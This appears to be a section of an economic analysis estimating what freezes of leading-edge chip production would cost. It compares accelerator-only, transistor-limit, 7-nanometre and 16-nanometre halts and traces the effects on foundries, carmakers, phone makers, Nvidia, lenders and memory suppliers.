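### Four freezes compared

The table compares four freezes by what the factories would lose and by what the chip designers would lose.

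| Freeze | Products that stop | Foundry revenue lost a year | Chip revenue lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators only | data-centre AI chips | $48 billion | $430 billion |
| Every chip over 30 billion transistors | also most server processors, larger laptop chips, mid-range and high-end gaming cards | $118 billion | $570 billion |
| Everything at 7 nanometres and below | also nearly all other PC processors, most phone processors, game consoles, the newest car computers | $169 billion | $672 billion |
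| Everything at 16 nanometres and below | also the cheapest smartphone processors, many chips for televisions, routers, storage drives and cars | $188 billion | $710 billion |

The foundry column adds up TSMC, Intel and Samsung, in that order, in billions of dollars:

- accelerators only: 25% of 187, plus 0, plus 1 = 48
- over 30 billion transistors: 47 for accelerators and 60 for other chips, plus 9, plus 2 = 118
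- 7 nanometres and below: 79% of 187, plus 13, plus 8 = 169
- 16 nanometres and below: 85% of 187, plus 18, plus 11 = 188

The figure of 60 is based on the assumption that three-quarters of TSMC's other computing business consists of chips over the limit. The 85% figure is based on the assumption that the 16-nanometre generation brings in another 6% of revenue, slightly less than in 2025. The shares for Intel and Samsung are guesses. The table counts Intel's main production process, "Intel 7" (formerly called 10-nanometre), as 7-nanometre because it is about as dense as TSMC's 7-nanometre node. All four rows cover logic chips only. Memory makers describe their current DRAM as "10-nanometre class", so a carelessly worded freeze at 16 nanometres would stop memory production too.

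For accelerators, the last column is four times the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to late October 2026. That figure includes Nvidia's networking equipment but leaves out AMD, Broadcom and every other accelerator company, so it's probably too low. For ordinary chips, the table doubles the foundry's revenue, since a designer with a gross margin of 50% sells a chip for twice what it costs to make. Some of those sales are notional, because Apple never sells its processors separately.

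AI's share depends heavily on whether one counts wafers, foundry revenue or chip revenue. Epoch AI estimates that chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about a tenth of leading-edge wafers in 2025. Accelerators bring in about a quarter of the foundry revenue in the bottom row and three-fifths of the chip revenue. Their share of chip revenue is higher partly because Nvidia's gross margin is about 75% and its prices also cover the HBM and often the whole server rack. A selective freeze would therefore stop production of fairly few wafers but eliminate a great deal of revenue. Even if ordinary chips sold for three times their foundry cost, accelerators would account for half of the chip revenue lost in the widest freeze.

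### The car-chip shortage of 2021

Lost chip revenue can understate the wider damage, because a missing chip can hold up a product worth far more. The best-measured case is the shortage of 2021. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, and foundries gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. When demand for cars recovered sooner than expected, carmakers had to wait for chips.

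The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in revenue, or about $27,000 a vehicle. S&P Global Mobility later put the loss at more than 9.5 million vehicles. At $550 of chips per vehicle, a typical amount at the time, the 7.7 million vehicles would have needed about $4.2 billion of chips. The lost revenue was therefore about 50 times the value of the chips. The true ratio was higher, because only a few of the chips for each vehicle were missing.

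Most of the chips in short supply in 2021 came from old production lines. The US Commerce Department surveyed chip makers and buyers and found the worst shortages in logic chips at 40 to 250 nanometres and analogue chips at 40 to 800 nanometres. A 7-nanometre or 16-nanometre halt would not affect those nodes, so it would not simply repeat the 2021 shortage.

But many cars now have a driver-assistance computer or dashboard processor made at 7 nanometres or below, and the small controllers that ran short in 2021 are moving to newer nodes. These controllers need memory that keeps its contents without power. TSMC's 16-nanometre version qualified for use in cars in 2025, and NXP, a large supplier of car chips, announced a 16-nanometre controller with this type of memory the same year.

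Carmakers could limit the damage by leaving out some features. In 2021, General Motors sold some cars without heated seats, and BMW sold some without touchscreens. Carmakers could also move chip designs to older nodes, which have some spare capacity. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's Wei described demand for ordinary chips on those nodes as "not that strong", apart from power-management chips and image sensors. But a new layout takes months or years, and a car chip then has to pass safety tests again.

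### From chips to products

Much less other spending depends on each dollar of accelerators than on each dollar of car chips. Companies spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, a little over twice Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Phone chips are in between. People buy about 1.25 billion smartphones a year at an average price of $450, for a total of about $560 billion. TSMC's smartphone revenue, doubled to allow for the chip designers' margin, is about $79 billion, a seventh of what people spend on smartphones.

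The next table shows roughly what finished products each freeze would stop in a full year, once stocks had run out. The estimates are based on yearly sales of 90 million cars, $225 billion of PCs and $100 billion of ordinary servers. The assumptions are that a 7-nanometre halt would stop four-fifths of phone sales by value and one car in ten, that a 16-nanometre halt would stop all smartphones and one car in four, and that the transistor limit would stop half the PCs by value and all the ordinary servers.

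| Freeze | AI data centres | Phones | PCs and ordinary servers | Cars | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators only | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Over 30 billion transistors | 1,000 | 0 | 210 | 0 | 1,210 |
| 7 nanometres and below | 1,000 | 450 | 325 | 240 | 2,015 |
| 16 nanometres and below | 1,000 | 560 | 325 | 610 | 2,495 |

The car figures are the least certain. Nobody has published a count of the car models that depend on a chip made at 16 nanometres or below, so the true share could be well above or below one in four.

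Extending a halt from 7 to 16 nanometres would add only $38 billion in lost chip revenue but nearly $500 billion in lost product sales, mostly of cars. It would also stop designers from falling back on the 16-nanometre generation, which TSMC used to make Nvidia's V100. A government could get most of that benefit at much lower cost by reviewing the few large 16-nanometre dies one by one.

The totals measure lost sales rather than economic damage. A cloud company that can't buy accelerators can use the money to build something else or pay it to shareholders. Households would keep their money too, but a family whose only laptop breaks would have trouble finding another. A selective freeze would first hurt a few dozen companies and their owners and lenders. A full halt would also hurt almost everyone who buys a phone, a computer or a car, especially people who can't afford to bid for the remaining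 stock.

### What estimates for Taiwan can and cannot tell

Several studies estimate the cost of losing Taiwan's chips, usually because of a war or blockade. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output, and that a blockade would cost about half that. Much of that cost comes from sanctions, disrupted shipping and financial panic, which a negotiated freeze would not bring, so the $10 trillion figure would greatly overstate the cost of a chip halt.

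Two other estimates are more useful because they single out chips. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association calculated in 2021 that if Taiwan's foundries stopped for a year, makers of electronic devices would lose about $490 billion in revenue. In 2022 Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that companies dependent on Taiwanese chips might lose as much as $1.6 trillion a year if Taiwan were blockaded. Rhodium counted more industries, which probably explains most of the difference.

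Rhodium's figure is close to the $1.5 trillion in the 16-nanometre row for everything except AI data centres, but the two cover different things. Taiwan's foundries also make old-node chips, which a leading-edge halt would not stop. A worldwide halt would stop Intel, Samsung and TSMC's American plants, which keep working in the Taiwan studies. Both studies also predate most of the AI boom. They are evidence that a full halt would cost between several hundred billion and a few trillion dollars a year.

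Taiwan would bear the most concentrated loss. Its economy produced about $900 billion in 2025, and TSMC's revenue from nodes at 7 nanometres and below is about $148 billion a year. Some of that revenue comes from Arizona and some pays for imported materials, but the loss could still exceed a tenth of the country's output.

### Stocks, repairs and restarting

A halt would have little effect on buyers in the first weeks. If governments let the factories finish the wafers they had started, chips would keep coming out for about three months. Scrapping the unfinished wafers at 7 nanometres and below would lose TSMC alone about $37 billion in eventual revenue. Once production stopped, buyers would depend on warehouse stocks, which can shrink quickly. According to the Commerce Department's survey, the typical chip buyer's supply fell from about 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Rumours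 of a freeze would set off hoarding, and the largest companies would probably get most of what was left.

Existing products would keep working. Around 5 billion smartphones are in use and 1.25 billion are sold each year, so each one lasts about four years on average. A one-year halt would stretch that to about five. The battery and screen usually fail first, and factories could keep making both. Second-hand phones would become more expensive, which would help people with a spare one to sell and hurt first-time buyers in poorer countries. The cheapest smartphones use 12-nanometre processors, which TSMC counts with its 16-nanometre generation, so a 7-nanometre halt would still leave these buyers new phones to choose from.

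Servers are similar. The large cloud companies spread the cost of a server over five or six years, and many servers run for longer, so a one-year halt would leave perhaps a sixth of them overdue for replacement. Hospitals, phone networks and banks would need small numbers of spare processors and storage drives. Under an exemption for spare parts, manufacturers could make these from existing designs, which reviewers would already know. In a halt of three years or more, failures would build up and the exemption would have to grow, until the halt began to resemble a selective freeze.

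Restarting a factory also takes time. After a winter storm cut power to Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the plant took about six weeks to return to normal production, and Samsung put the damage at up to 400 billion won, then about $360 million. After a fire at its Naka factory the following month, the Japanese chip maker Renesas took about three months to regain full capacity. Both plants used older manufacturing processes and had stopped without warning. A planned shutdown should be easier to recover from, but a leading-edge line is more delicate.

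If a 7-nanometre halt lasted three months and restarting took another six weeks, the factories would lose four and a half months of output, worth about $63 billion at foundry prices. No one has published a figure for restarting a leading-edge factory after several idle years. Sealed machines might hold up better than the workforce, since engineers would take other jobs and the knowledge of how to tune each process would fade. A long halt would also set back research and delay the chips of the 2030s. TSMC said in July that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new node, build the capacity for it and reach volume production.

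### Could the factories afford it?

TSMC could survive a selective freeze fairly comfortably. Without accelerators, its revenue would fall from $187 billion a year to about $140 billion, which is still more than it earned in all of 2025. Its operating margin was 58.7% in the third quarter of 2026, so its costs are about $77 billion a year. Even if it saved nothing by making fewer chips, it would still make an operating profit of over $60 billion. The drop in revenue would be somewhat larger in practice, because demand for the server processors and networking chips that go into AI data centres would fall too.

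The new factories are a bigger problem. TSMC planned to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, compared with $101 billion over the previous three years, and it had nearly 20 factories under construction. In July, it raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, citing strong demand from its leading American customers. A selective freeze would remove the main reason for this expansion. TSMC could delay the plants it had barely begun, which would take work away from construction workers and the makers of chip machinery, but its shareholders would bear the cost of the nearly finished ones. Packaging lines would be worst affected, because ordinary products rarely need CoWoS.

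A 7-nanometre halt would leave TSMC with about $39 billion of revenue and $77 billion of costs, a gap of $38 billion a year. The company held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, so it could cover that gap for around three years if it also stopped expanding and its lenders stayed calm. The money might last longer, because idle factories use fewer materials and less power, and part of the cost is depreciation on machines already paid for. Governments could instead pay TSMC to keep its plants and staff ready. That would cost them $38 billion a year, about as much as the US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside for factory subsidies in total.

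Intel is much less able to absorb losses. It would lose most of its business under a 7-nanometre halt, and it had been losing money for most of the two years before 2026. The US government, which took a stake of about 10% in August 2025, would share the loss.

### Nvidia, lenders and share prices

Nvidia would lose the most from a selective freeze. Data centres supplied 93% of its revenue in the latest quarter, when its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The rest of its business, which includes gaming cards and car computers, brought in $8.2 billion. With only that revenue, Nvidia would still be a large chip company, but about a fourteenth of its present size. Its supply commitments had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, six times the quarter's profit, according to secwatch.observer's summary of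 the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If a freeze released Nvidia from those contracts, the loss would pass to the memory makers, packaging companies and server builders that had expanded to fill them.

Much of the money for AI data centres is borrowed. In 2025 Morgan Stanley projected that companies would spend about $2.9 trillion on data centres from 2025 to 2028, and that roughly half would have to come from outside investors and lenders. Spending has since grown faster than projected. The debt most exposed to a freeze is the debt that depends on chips factories have yet to deliver, and there is no public figure for how large it is. A half-built data centre without accelerators might not earn enough to repay its lenders, who include insurance companies and pension funds.

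Lenders who have already financed working accelerators would probably do better. These chips normally lose value quickly because faster ones replace them. Under a freeze, no faster ones would arrive, so existing chips would be scarce and hold their value for longer. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the smaller cloud companies would charge customers more to rent them. A freeze would move wealth from companies that planned to buy accelerators to companies that already had them. Governments could tax the windfall and use the money to compensate some of the losers. If the same agreement also restricted how people used existing chips, much of the windfall would disappear.

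Share prices would react on the day of the announcement. Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025, when it made up about 8% of the S&P 500 index, so anyone with an ordinary American retirement fund owned some of it. That month Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-ranking official at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in *The Economist* that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households over $20 trillion and foreign investors over $15 trillion, and take about two percentage points off US economic growth. Her estimate is for a fall in the whole market from any cause. A selective freeze might cause a smaller fall, because Apple and most other companies could keep selling their products. A full halt would hit those companies too, so it would probably frighten investors at least as much.

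People who use AI would keep the models they have, but access would become more expensive and improvements would come more slowly. No company's accounts would record this loss. Estimates of the value at stake vary widely. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would raise world output by 7% over ten years, while in 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu put the gain for the United States at around 1%. Both estimates predate the AI systems of 2026, which can do much more. For supporters of a freeze, slower progress is the purpose, and they would weigh this loss against the risks they hope to avoid.

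A selective freeze would also harm some ordinary products by mistake, as the shipment pauses of November 2026 did. If reviews delayed every ordinary chip at 7 nanometres and below by two weeks, designers would collect about $9 billion of their yearly revenue late. If reviewers wrongly blocked 1% of those chips by value, designers would lose about $2.4 billion a year. At the ratio of product value to chip value for phones, the blocked chips would hold up about $17 billion of finished products. These sums are serious for the companies concerned, but small compared with the cost of a full halt.

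### Who would gain from a selective freeze?

Buyers of ordinary electronics would benefit somewhat, because AI has been crowding them out. In July, TSMC said that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets, and that it was dividing its leading-edge wafers among server processors, graphics chips and other accelerators to balance their supply. Stopping accelerators would free the wafers they use. Much of that capacity could go to whatever chips were in demand, because TSMC can shift some capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre nodes.

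Other customers might not buy all the freed wafers. TSMC reports a large gap between supply and demand, but much of that demand comes from AI companies, and Wei joked on the July call that even honest customer forecasts add up to more than true demand. If phone and PC makers didn't want all the wafers, TSMC would have to cut prices or leave machines idle. Lower prices would hurt TSMC's shareholders and benefit its other customers.

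Memory would probably bring the larger benefit. If HBM takes up a fifth of the wafers that memory makers use for DRAM, converting that capacity to ordinary DRAM would raise its supply by a quarter (from 80 wafers in every 100 to 100). AI server makers would also stop buying ordinary memory in bulk. Analysts expected the price of SK Hynix's ordinary DRAM to rise 265% in 2026. At that rate, phone memory that cost $30 in 2025 would cost about $110. If a freeze reversed half of the increase, phone makers would save $40 on each phone, or $50 billion a year on 1.25 billion phones, and competition would lead them to pass some of that on to buyers.

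The memory makers would pay for most of this through lower profits. Wei said in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. Margins like that depend on scarcity, so SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would lose both their HBM sales and much of the profit on ordinary memory. South Korea, where two of the three are based, would lose tax revenue and exports. Under a full halt, the same companies would have surplus memory and far fewer new phones and PCs to put it in.
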